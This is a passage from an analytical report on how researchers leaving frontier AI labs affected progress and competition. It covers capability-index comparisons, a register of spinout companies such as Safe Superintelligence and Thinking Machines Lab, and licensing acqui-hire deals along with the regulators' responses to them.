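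The 17 changes of lead make that ability look more evenly spread than it is, because Epoch AI counts a change whenever a new model takes the lead, even if the same company made the previous leader. In about half of the changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI's models led for roughly four-fifths of the days in the period. After September 2024, Google was the only other company to lead for at least a day, and it led for about six weeks in total. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of lead. Labs now release models more often, which produces more changes of lead even if the labs are no closer in ability.

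When Claude 2 came out in July 2023, it scored 6.5 points below GPT-4. By May 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within two points of each other. The 2024 departures came after the gap had narrowed, so they can't have caused it to narrow. The 2020–21 departures partly explain the narrowing because they led to the creation of Anthropic.

Google's progress is harder to attribute to departures. It caught up after all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left, with a merged lab and a great deal of computing power. Other developers are fairly close behind. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

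Rising investment and published methods therefore probably did more than departures to narrow the gap between labs. But the effects of investment and departures are hard to separate, since investors gave Anthropic and other new labs billions of dollars partly because of who had founded them.

### How small a delay the index could show

At 15.5 points a year, the frontier moves about 1.3 points a month. In Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, the error range for a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points either way. A difference-in-differences calculation uses four such scores. If their errors are independent, the error range for the result is twice as wide (the square root of four), or about 6 points either way, which is equal to nearly five months of progress.

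Some of the error is probably shared between models and would cancel out, making the method more precise than this. But the ranges in the mid-2026 table are wider, and the one for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 165.9. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier scores and slightly behind in the later ones.

Release dates add uncertainty. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost four months after o3. If departures had delayed GPT-5 by six weeks, the gap would still have looked ordinary.

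A delay would therefore have to last about half a year to stand out in the scores. Losing even a whole team at the leading lab may delay the frontier by only a few months, which this test would probably miss. Finding no delay in the scores is very weak evidence that departures didn't slow progress.

Meta's record has a fall large enough to see. The table compares its best models with the leading model when each came out.

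| Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 113.2 | GPT-4 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | 154.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.3 |

Meta fell back by about 11 points between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, much more than the likely error. This confirms that something went wrong at Meta, but it doesn't make the 2023 departures a more likely cause, because Meta had closed nearly the whole gap after them.

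The index can't be used to compare OpenAI's models before and after Anthropic's founders left. The public version excludes models released before 2023, and even the extended version goes back only to December 2021, a year after the founders began to leave.

### Better measures

Fletcher and Khan have tried to trace the effects of career moves by reconstructing each lab's history. They look for decisions that later had large consequences and follow the projects that branched off, and they cover Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and the founders of Mistral separately. This approach can show how knowledge moved between labs, but estimating how many months a departure delayed a lab requires data that is mostly internal to the companies.

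The most useful data would be labs' training schedules from before a group left, which give planned dates for the next models and experiments. A lab, or outside evaluators it gave access to, could compare delays on the projects that lost people with delays on its other projects over the same months. Both sets of projects would have the same managers and draw on the same supply of chips, so this would be much fairer than comparing OpenAI with Google. It would still understate the effect of the departures if the lab moved its best remaining people onto the damaged projects, because that would delay the other projects too.

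Labs can also measure their models more precisely than outsiders can. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A lab could use such an index to score unfinished models every few weeks instead of waiting for a release.

Outsiders could build another measure by matching the names in detailed staff credits, like those for GPT-4, to later employers and calculating what share of each team had left by a given date. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, so they could then check whether a lab that lost its mathematics specialists fell behind in mathematics more than in other subjects. This method would require labs to keep publishing detailed credits, and a long list of names doesn't show whose work was essential.

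Staff-tracking companies have some of the other data. In June 2025, Nolan reported figures from the venture-capital firm SignalFire on the share of employees hired in the previous two years who had stayed.

| Lab | Recent hires who stayed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

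OpenAI kept fewer of its recent hires than Anthropic or DeepMind did, yet its models led the index for most of that period. Four labs are too few to establish a pattern. The retention figures also leave out the departures that matter most here, such as those of Sutskever, Schulman and Mira Murati, because all three had worked at OpenAI for much longer than two years. A more useful dataset would record each person's seniority, team and leaving date.

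Researchers could average the results of many departures. If each comparison is uncertain by 6 points either way, detecting a typical delay of two months, or 2.6 points, would take at least six independent cases. In practice it would take more, because labs' scores vary for many reasons besides measurement error, and most of the known departures involve the same few companies.

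## How many leavers' companies became frontier rivals

Senior researchers from the leading labs have started dozens of AI companies since 2019. Of 22 well-known ones, only Anthropic and xAI have become frontier rivals. That is 9%, but the share ranges from about 4% to 29% depending on which companies are counted.

### The register

The table lists companies that began in 2019 or later and set out to train their own AI models. At least one founder of each had recently led research, or co-written a well-known paper, at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. To count as a frontier rival, a company must have released a general-purpose model no more than about six months behind the leader. "Absorbed" means that a larger company hired the founders or the team.

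| Group | Company | Year | Origin labs | Money raised | Work and present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier rival | Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | $81.3 billion in its listing alone | Claude; listed in November 2026 |
| Frontier rival | xAI | 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | $20 billion in one 2026 round | Grok; now part of SpaceX |
| Below the frontier | Cohere | 2019 | Google | Over $1 billion | Command models for businesses |
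| Below the frontier | Reka | 2022 | DeepMind, Google, Meta | $110 million in 2025 | Small and mid-sized models |
| Below the frontier | Mistral | 2023 | Meta, Google DeepMind | €3 billion in 2026 | Mistral Large 4 |
| Below the frontier | Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | $2 billion, with $5 billion more expected | Tinker, Inkling |
| Another niche | Inceptive | 2021 | Google | $100 million in 2023 | Molecules for medicines |
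| Another niche | Sakana AI | 2023 | Google | Over $300 million | Combining models, automating research |
| Another niche | H Company | 2023 | Google DeepMind | $220 million | Agents that operate software |
| Another niche | Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in 2025 | A coding tool; has promised open general models |
| Another niche | Periodic Labs | 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million | New materials |
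| Another niche | Ricursive Intelligence | 2025 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | $300 million in 2026 | Chip design |
| Another niche | AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | $1.03 billion | World models |
| Absorbed | Adept | 2021 | OpenAI, Google | $350 million in 2023 | Founders to Amazon, 2024 |
| Absorbed | Character.AI | 2021 | Google | $150 million in 2023 | Founders to Google, 2024; filed for bankruptcy in 2026 |
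| Absorbed | Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind | $1.3 billion in 2023 | Founders to Microsoft, 2024 |
| Absorbed | Essential AI | 2023 | Google | About $57 million in 2023 | Team to Nvidia, 2026 |
| Nothing released | Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | $7 billion to $8 billion | Secret research |
| Nothing released | Humans& | 2025 | xAI, Anthropic, Google | Sought $1 billion | Models that collaborate with people |
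| Nothing released | Recursive Superintelligence | 2026 | Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | $650 million | Self-improving AI |
| Nothing released | Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| Nothing released | Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion | Automated research |

Several of the entries for OpenAI's former staff come from *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026), and *The AI graveyard* (Forristal) reports the bankruptcy. *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 companies, including an accounting firm and a company that engineers plants to absorb more carbon dioxide. The two frontier rivals among them are again Anthropic and xAI.

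This list of leavers' companies is incomplete. It omits Physical Intelligence, which trains AI for robots and has founders from Google, and a number of biology companies. None of these is a frontier rival, so a full list would show a smaller share of rivals. The current list also omits Mirendil, a startup founded by former Anthropic researchers, because its funding and output are poorly documented.

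Google DeepMind has supplied the most founders. *The rise of the neolab*, by the venture-capital firm Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 founders from DeepMind at the researcher-led startups it calls neolabs. That is more than from the other three frontier labs it covers combined. None of the companies founded solely by people who left DeepMind has become a frontier rival.

### How the share changes with the rule

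| Rule | Frontier rivals | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register as it stands | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| Without xAI | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| With OpenAI added | 3 | 23 | 13% |
| Only companies founded by the end of 2023 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Only companies whose main product is a general-purpose model | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Counting any company that ever claimed to be close | 4 | 22 | 18% |
| The 12 older companies plus 40 neolabs | 2 | 52 | 4% |

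The 29% is a narrower measure than the others because it includes only companies that have succeeded in building and selling a general model. If Inflection's chatbot, Pi, doesn't qualify, excluding the company would raise the share to a third.

The fairest figure is probably 17%, since the younger companies have had little time. Anthropic took about three years to release a model that was by some measures the best publicly available. A company founded in 2024 would do so in 2027 if it moved at the same speed. But 17% is likely too high for a lab starting now, because it reflects a period when entry was much cheaper.

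Mistral and Inflection also count if briefly approaching the frontier is enough. Mistral qualifies based on its claim about Mistral Large in February 2024. Inflection said the next month that its new model averaged more than 94% of GPT-4's performance. Both companies relied on their own tests, and neither kept up with the frontier.

The last row uses Radical Ventures' count of more than 40 neolabs, which have raised $40 billion between them. Some of their founders came straight from universities, so the count isn't limited to companies started by people who left labs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a narrower count by The Economist, which found 29 neolabs founded over two years, of which fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Radical Ventures owns stakes in several neolabs and has reason to promote them, but it too expects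 most never to reach the frontier.

All these shares are based on one or two successes. If the 22 companies were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 29%.

### Whether OpenAI and xAI belong

OpenAI falls outside the register because it began in 2015. It resembles the companies in the table in that Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found it. But its other founders included Sam Altman, who ran a startup investment firm, and Greg Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe. OpenAI also started as a nonprofit research lab and took seven years to release ChatGPT. Its history shows that a new lab can overtake an older one that some of its people came from, but not how often that happens.

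xAI is a weaker example of a rival created by departures than its place in the table suggests. Igor Babuschkin came from DeepMind and Kyle Kosic from OpenAI, but Elon Musk started the company and found the money. If those two had stayed put, Musk would presumably have hired others. Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024 and Babuschkin left in 2025, yet xAI still ranked above Google on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026. In the spring of 2026, however, its best model was about five months behind the leading one on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

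xAI shows that a very rich founder can build a frontier lab by hiring from existing ones. This is relevant to whether researchers' mobility creates competition, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a research team leaves to start its own company. Anthropic is the only clear example of such a team building a frontier lab.

New competitors also don't have to come from the established labs. Two of the six labs that ranked above Google that September were Moonshot and Z.AI, Chinese companies that did not begin with senior teams leaving American labs. Kahn and Goldman point out that such companies don't compete for the same staff, so they avoid a problem that has troubled most of the American startups.

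### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor and former head of AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, who had worked at OpenAI. They said the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. They planned to sell nothing until they had built it, so that they would not have to schedule their work around earning revenue.

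Investors funded this plan largely because of Sutskever's reputation. SSI raised $1 billion within four months, at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in early 2025, at a valuation of roughly $30 billion. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI had about 20 employees at the time. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" and was not using OpenAI's methods.

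Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, but SSI refused. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the role. SSI lost its main fundraiser and manager, but this probably hurt its research less than losing Sutskever, its chief scientist, would have. It also raised far more money after Gross left than before.

Most of that money came from Nvidia in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Singh cites The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which brings SSI's total to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

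According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), Nvidia agreed to invest only after seeing some of SSI's secret research. This is better evidence than a valuation, because Nvidia has experts who can judge the research. But SSI will presumably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips, so the investment costs Nvidia less than it would cost most other investors.

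In August 2026, rumours spread that SSI was about to release a model. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) traces them to two investors. Gavin Baker, whose fund owns part of SSI, said on a podcast that the company's first model was due that month. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI backer, wrote that he had gained access to the year's most important model, without saying whose it was.

Globes describes speculation that SSI's model can go on learning after its training ends. Today's language models have fixed parameters after training, so they can use a document during a conversation but don't retain the information afterward. A model that updated its parameters as it read could keep what it learned, though it might also lose older knowledge or its safety training. If SSI, which has about 50 employees, had solved this problem, it would have something that every frontier lab wants.

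SSI had no reported releases by early December, so it is not a frontier rival, and outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of the other labs or far behind them. Its silence may have been good for people who worry about a race, because no lab is known to have changed its plans in response to SSI the way OpenAI did in response to Anthropic's chatbot.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's company was a stronger candidate than SSI to become the next Anthropic. About 20 people joined it from OpenAI, including the leaders of OpenAI's post-training, and it planned to release products. Its $2 billion seed round in July 2025 was the largest ever in Silicon Valley.

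Their first product, Tinker, came out in a limited test version that October. It helps researchers and developers fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further to do better at a particular task. Customers at first used Tinker on other developers' open-weight models, so the company was selling its founders' knowledge of post-training without having a model of its own.

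It also began losing founders that month, when Andrew Tulloch went to Meta. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph. Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving. Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for weeks. Lia Guy followed them to OpenAI within days.

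The former OpenAI researcher who put these exits down mainly to money also told Kahn and Goldman that unclear product plans had frustrated staff, but that the company had since dealt with this. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to OpenAI's product organisation, which fits the idea that they wanted to ship more.

Lilian Weng left in July, the fourth co-founder to go in less than a year. She said that the job of co-founder had been bad for her health and that she would prefer a narrower role. Axios relayed a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. By then OpenAI had recovered much of the team it lost in 2024, so any lasting harm from those departures is smaller than the original list of names suggests.

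The company released its first model in the same month. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Anyone can download it, and the company hopes to earn money by hosting customised versions on Tinker. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that the model ranked highest among American open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index but trailed the best Chinese ones.

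Inkling had an odd weakness for a model from specialists in post-training. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 40% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 63% of the rest, though it could have declined to answer. The developers had also used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, to generate some of the early post-training data. They said they would not need such help for their next model.

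In November the company announced Inkling 2 Small. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports a score of 31 on a revised version of the same index, well above the first Inkling's. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 that month. The comparison is a little unfair because Inkling 2 Small is the smaller model of its generation and uses only 17 billion parameters at a time, but nothing suggests that a larger version would close the 30-point gap.

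Investors in Thinking Machines Lab seem untroubled. iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported in November that the venture-capital firm Accel was leading a $5 billion round, expected to close that month, at a valuation of $40 billion. That is more than three times the company's 2025 valuation of $12 billion, though less than the $50 billion it had discussed a year earlier. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) reported during the talks that Nvidia would provide about half the money.

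Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, says that a third of the Thinking Machines team has left. The company still had about 200 employees in July, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. It has hired enough people to replace those who left and has trained two models from scratch, but it has not turned the people who led post-training at OpenAI into a lab that competes with OpenAI.

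### What set Anthropic apart

Anthropic started when frontier models were much cheaper to train. Outside estimates put the computing for GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, enough for about 25 such runs. In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it could soon approach $1 billion. At $200 million to $1 billion a run, Thinking Machines Lab's record $2 billion seed round would pay for two to ten runs. These training costs exclude salaries and the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

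Investors have made up for much of this increase. Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and that neolabs have raised about seven times as much in a single year. The firm now considers guaranteed access to computing power over several years a tighter constraint than money. Established labs order so many chips that suppliers serve them first. But a new lab can spend nearly all its computing on research because it has few customers to serve.

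Anthropic secured its computing power early, from Google and Amazon. Both invested in 2023, when they wanted to counter Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and both supplied data centres. Those partnerships are now largely settled, so a new lab has to offer a cloud company something that Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't. SSI and Thinking Machines Lab have turned to Nvidia, which benefits from having more customers who don't design their own chips.

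Anthropic also had most of the people who had led work on GPT-3, at a time when hardly anyone outside OpenAI had trained such a model. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab knew just as much about their own part of the work, but by 2025 several other labs knew it too, so it gave the company less of an advantage.

It is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most, because only one company had them all. xAI started two years later than Anthropic and caught up by building enormous data centres, so computing power can make up for a late start. Inflection had an early start, well-known founders and more than $1 billion, but gave up after two years. People liked its chatbot, but the company had no good way to earn money from it. Thinking Machines Lab started with a team who knew each other but could not keep them together, whereas Anthropic has kept its staff better than its main rivals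 have.

### The labs of 2025 and 2026

Few of the newest labs are trying to repeat what Anthropic did. Liam Fedus, who ran post-training at OpenAI after Zoph left, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a former colleague from Google. They want AI systems to discover materials such as better superconductors. Humans&, led by Eric Zelikman from xAI, has founders from nearly every large lab and is developing models that work with people. Reflection AI comes closest to competing directly with the frontier labs, since it has promised open-weight general models trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

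These companies take skilled people away from the frontier labs and, for now, put little competitive pressure on them. Fedus's absence may have slowed OpenAI's post-training, and no product from Periodic Labs has pushed OpenAI to go faster. The founding of these companies could therefore have slowed frontier AI progress slightly, whereas Anthropic's founding probably sped it up.

Labs that want to automate AI research could speed up the frontier without selling a rival model. Recursive Superintelligence has the most direct plan. Its founders, who came from Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, want to build an AI system that improves itself and uses each improvement to find the next. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the company had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, with fewer than 30 employees and no product. Discovery Loop has a similar aim, and Radical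 Ventures puts another startup, Inherent, in the same group.

Ricursive Intelligence works on a slower version of the idea. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led a project at Google that used reinforcement learning to arrange the components of a chip. Better chips would train better models, which could then design better chips. Manufacturing each new chip takes a long time, so any effect on the frontier is probably years away. Periodic Labs also automates research, but in physics and chemistry, so it would affect AI only indirectly.

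A startup's method for automating AI research could reach the frontier labs if the startup sold it, published it or lost the people who know it. A large company could also hire the whole team, which Radical Ventures considers the usual outcome for a neolab that neither reaches the frontier nor fails outright. In each case, the method would reach companies with enough computing power to make the most of it.

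None of these companies has published evidence that its system improves AI faster than a good research team does. They may also lose their specialists to the frontier labs, which are working on the same problem. Weng, who had helped found a new lab, reportedly chose to do her work on self-improvement at OpenAI.

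## Deals that brought founders back to large companies

Between March 2024 and August 2026, large technology companies hired the leaders of at least nine AI startups without buying the startups outright. In most cases they paid for a licence to the startup's technology, an arrangement called a licensing acqui-hire. None of the nine was a frontier rival when its founders left, so the deals removed little competition at the frontier. They may still have sped up AI development by making it less risky for researchers to leave a lab and start a company.

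### How a licensing acqui-hire works

The best-documented case is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it and published most of the terms. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both formerly of DeepMind, had founded Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman, and the company made a chatbot called Pi. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five agreements:

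1. Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft made its job offers only once it had this waiver.
2. Microsoft offered every employee a job, and almost all of them accepted.
3. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so its new employees could go on using what they had built.
4. Microsoft increased the credit it was already giving Inflection.
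5. Microsoft lent some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

The CMA removed the prices, but the American Action Forum, a think tank, puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. If the founders had simply resigned, those investors would have owned a company with no team, and they could have sued or refused to back the founders again. Much of the licence fee was therefore, in effect, a payment for the investors' consent. The fee was only about half of the $1.3 billion Inflection raised in 2023, so it can't have repaid every investor in full by itself.

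Inflection kept its models and its chatbot, Pi. It appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. Five months later it limited free use of Pi to save computing power.

This form of deal also avoids an early review by American regulators. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), US law requires companies to notify the government before they acquire "assets or stock" in a deal above a certain size. Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) gives the threshold as $133.9 million. Companies argue that hiring people is not buying an asset. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as buying one either, because the startup can still license the same technology to others.

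Besides avoiding review, a licensing deal lets a large company hire a startup's people without buying assets it doesn't need. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, since it already had its own assistant, Copilot.

### The main deals

The sums below come mostly from press reports.

| Date | Buyer and startup | Reported sum | Who moved | Founders from a frontier lab? | What became of the startup |
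|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | $650 million | Almost all staff | Yes, DeepMind | Turned to business customers |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | About $330 million | Founders and about 66% of staff | Yes, OpenAI and Google | Continued with a small team |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 others | Yes, Google | Kept running its chatbots under a new chief executive |
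| August 2024 | Amazon, Covariant | About $400 million | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | Yes, OpenAI | Continued under a new chief executive |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | Alexandr Wang and a small group | No | Cut 14% of its staff a month later |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 others | No | Cognition, another startup, bought the rest within days |
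| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | About $20 billion | Founder and most staff | Partly, a Google chip designer | Kept its cloud service |
| May 2026 | Google, Contextual AI | $80 million to $90 million | Chief executive and more than 20 researchers | Yes, Meta, by way of Hugging Face | Lost its chief executive |
| August 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6 billion | The team | No | Nvidia invested in what was left |

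CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* gives the figures for Contextual AI. The figures for Poolside come from The CODEW's *Daily Tech Briefing* (2026), a blog that also reports that Nvidia used the same structure with Groq. Unlike the other companies, Meta bought almost half of Scale AI instead of buying a licence.

Large companies paid about $4 billion in total for deals with the five startups whose founders had done AI research at a frontier lab, and about $43 billion for the other four. So they developed this kind of deal largely to hire researchers who had left the leading labs, then spent far more on coding tools, chips and data. Google's deal with Character.AI is the only one of the nine in which a company paid to rehire people who had left it.

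### What Google got for $2.7 billion

Noam Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024 and announced about 22 months later, in June 2026, that he was leaving again, for OpenAI. If the whole $2.7 billion counts as the price of hiring him, Google paid roughly $120 million a month.

NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) estimates that Shazeer owned 30% to 40% of Character.AI and reports that he made between $750 million and $1 billion from its deal with Google. The rest of the money went to other shareholders, including investors. Google also hired his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of their colleagues.

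The licence to the startup's technology was probably the least valuable part of these deals. The CMA noted in its Inflection decision that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it. Google already had stronger general-purpose models than Character.AI, so it was mainly paying for people.

The value of Google's $2.7 billion deal for Shazeer's group depends on how much the group improved Gemini. Google's models took the lead while Shazeer was there, but the company had also merged its two labs and bought a great deal of computing power. The deal equals 3% of the roughly $90 billion Alphabet spent on capital investments in 2025, so it paid for itself if the group helped Google get 3% more out of one year's investment. That is plausible because Shazeer's colleagues credit him with making networks run well on real hardware, but nobody outside Google can check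 it.

Google also kept Shazeer away from OpenAI for those 22 months. Sam Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, and that it "only took 10 years" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). But Shazeer had just helped to run Gemini when he joined OpenAI, so he knows which approaches worked there and which failed. OpenAI would have learned much less about Google if it had hired him from Character.AI.

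A company that buys a startup outright is better able to keep the founders because it can usually make them agree not to compete. This is true even in California, which bans most noncompete agreements but makes an exception for people who sell their business. Google didn't buy Character.AI, so the exception may not have applied to Shazeer. Deals that avoid a merger review may therefore also make it easier for founders to leave again.

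### How long the people stay

At least one other founder hired in 2024 left within two years. David Luan of Adept left Amazon in February 2026, after about 20 months. Suleyman and Simonyan were still at Microsoft after about 20 months, when Suleyman announced a new "superintelligence" team in November 2025 with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Amazon promoted Pieter Abbeel of Covariant in December 2025 to lead research on its most advanced models. Wang was still leading Meta's AI division when it released Muse Spark, ten months after he arrived. The later deals are too recent to judge.

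Economists have much better data on ordinary acquisitions. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2018) used US census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups that larger companies acquired between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with people of similar age, earnings and sex who had joined the same companies in the same years through normal hiring. In the first year, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, and high earners were especially likely to leave.

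Kim argues that acquired employees leave because they never chose their new employer. To test this, he measured how "entrepreneurial" each company was by the share of its departing staff who joined startups. Acquired employees were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year if their startup scored higher than the buyer on this measure. The same mismatch made no difference to regular hires, who had known what they were joining.

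This suggests that licensing deals should keep people better than ordinary acquisitions do, because each employee receives an offer and can refuse it, as some of Inflection's staff did. But Kim's finding about high earners is a bad sign for buyers, since few workers have better outside offers than leading AI researchers. Kim left founders and the earliest employees out of his main sample, though he reports that including them doesn't change the results. His data also don't separate resignations from dismissals.

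*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), a later version of the paper, finds a smaller turnover gap when the founders stay and when the buyer runs the startup as a separate unit. When a founder such as Shazeer leaves, the buyer may therefore have more trouble keeping the colleagues who came with him.

Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that acquired employees are more likely than regular hires to leave and found a competing business. An acqui-hire might therefore only delay the next spinout.

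### What regulators have decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. Microsoft had argued that people had individually chosen to change jobs, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that Inflection still controlled its own products. But the CMA looked at the economic result. Microsoft had obtained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which it couldn't have assembled by hiring the same number of people separately. The CMA treated this team-specific knowledge as part of a business, and added that hiring a team can count as a merger even when the buyer gets no other assets.

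The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal, because it found that Inflection hardly affected its competitors. Pi accounted for less than 5% of British visits to chatbot websites and had failed to keep its users. Its main selling point was emotional intelligence, but rivals didn't regard that as a threat and could have copied it. None of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's model found anything that made it more attractive than established competitors' models.

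The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection was too small to trigger an automatic review. The Commission dropped the matter that September, after a court ruling limited its power to examine such deals at the request of member states. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), the Commission has since published a draft overhaul of its merger guidelines, the first in two decades. Such guidelines cover how to judge a merger, so they may have little effect on deals that the Commission has no power to review.

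In 2024, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into the Inflection and Adept deals, and in 2025 that the Justice Department was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI. No public case is known to have followed. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced a wider examination in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), cited the Windsurf and Groq deals and urged both agencies not to let large companies escape the usual reviews. By March, the FTC's top antitrust official was saying that these deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

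Ferguson was less certain what to do about these deals. He told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC had got better at discovering deals before they closed, but was still studying whether its legal powers were sufficient. A completed deal is hard to undo, particularly when the buyer mostly acquired people. He also said that competition among language-model developers was so intense that buyers were more likely to want a startup's technology than to want to eliminate a competitor. Nvidia made its deal with Poolside two months later, despite the warnings.

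### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

A company can also gain from hiring a team that it can't use well. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, show this with a model of two competing firms and a startup in an unrelated market. The startup's team may suit a firm well or badly, and each firm knows only its own match. The first firm can make an offer, and if the startup refuses, the second firm gets a turn. A badly matched first firm will still buy if:

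(chance that the rival is well matched) × (harm if the rival gets the team) > (value lost by moving the team)

A firm may hire a startup's team to keep it from a rival, even if the team was more productive on its own. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. Suppose that hiring the team would destroy $20 million of value, but the firm would lose $60 million if a well-matched rival got the team, and there is a 50% chance that the rival is well matched. The firm hires the team because the expected loss of $30 million is greater than the $20 million cost, and some of the team's talent is wasted. A firm can license a technology it hoards to whoever would use it best, but it can't do this with employees because it doesn't own them.

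The hoarding model only partly fits the AI deals, since it suits small, little-known teams better than famous founders. Hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors and firms discover the startup one after another, and less likely when several firms bid at once or the startup can bargain hard. Shazeer was well known in AI and could have gone to several companies. Google also gave him a leading role in its most important project, so it did not waste his talent.

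### The effect on the pace of AI

Absorbing a startup slows AI development only if the startup had been pushing the leading labs to move faster. The CMA found no such pressure from Inflection. Adept and Character.AI had not reached the frontier either, and they probably could not have built frontier models without far more computing power.

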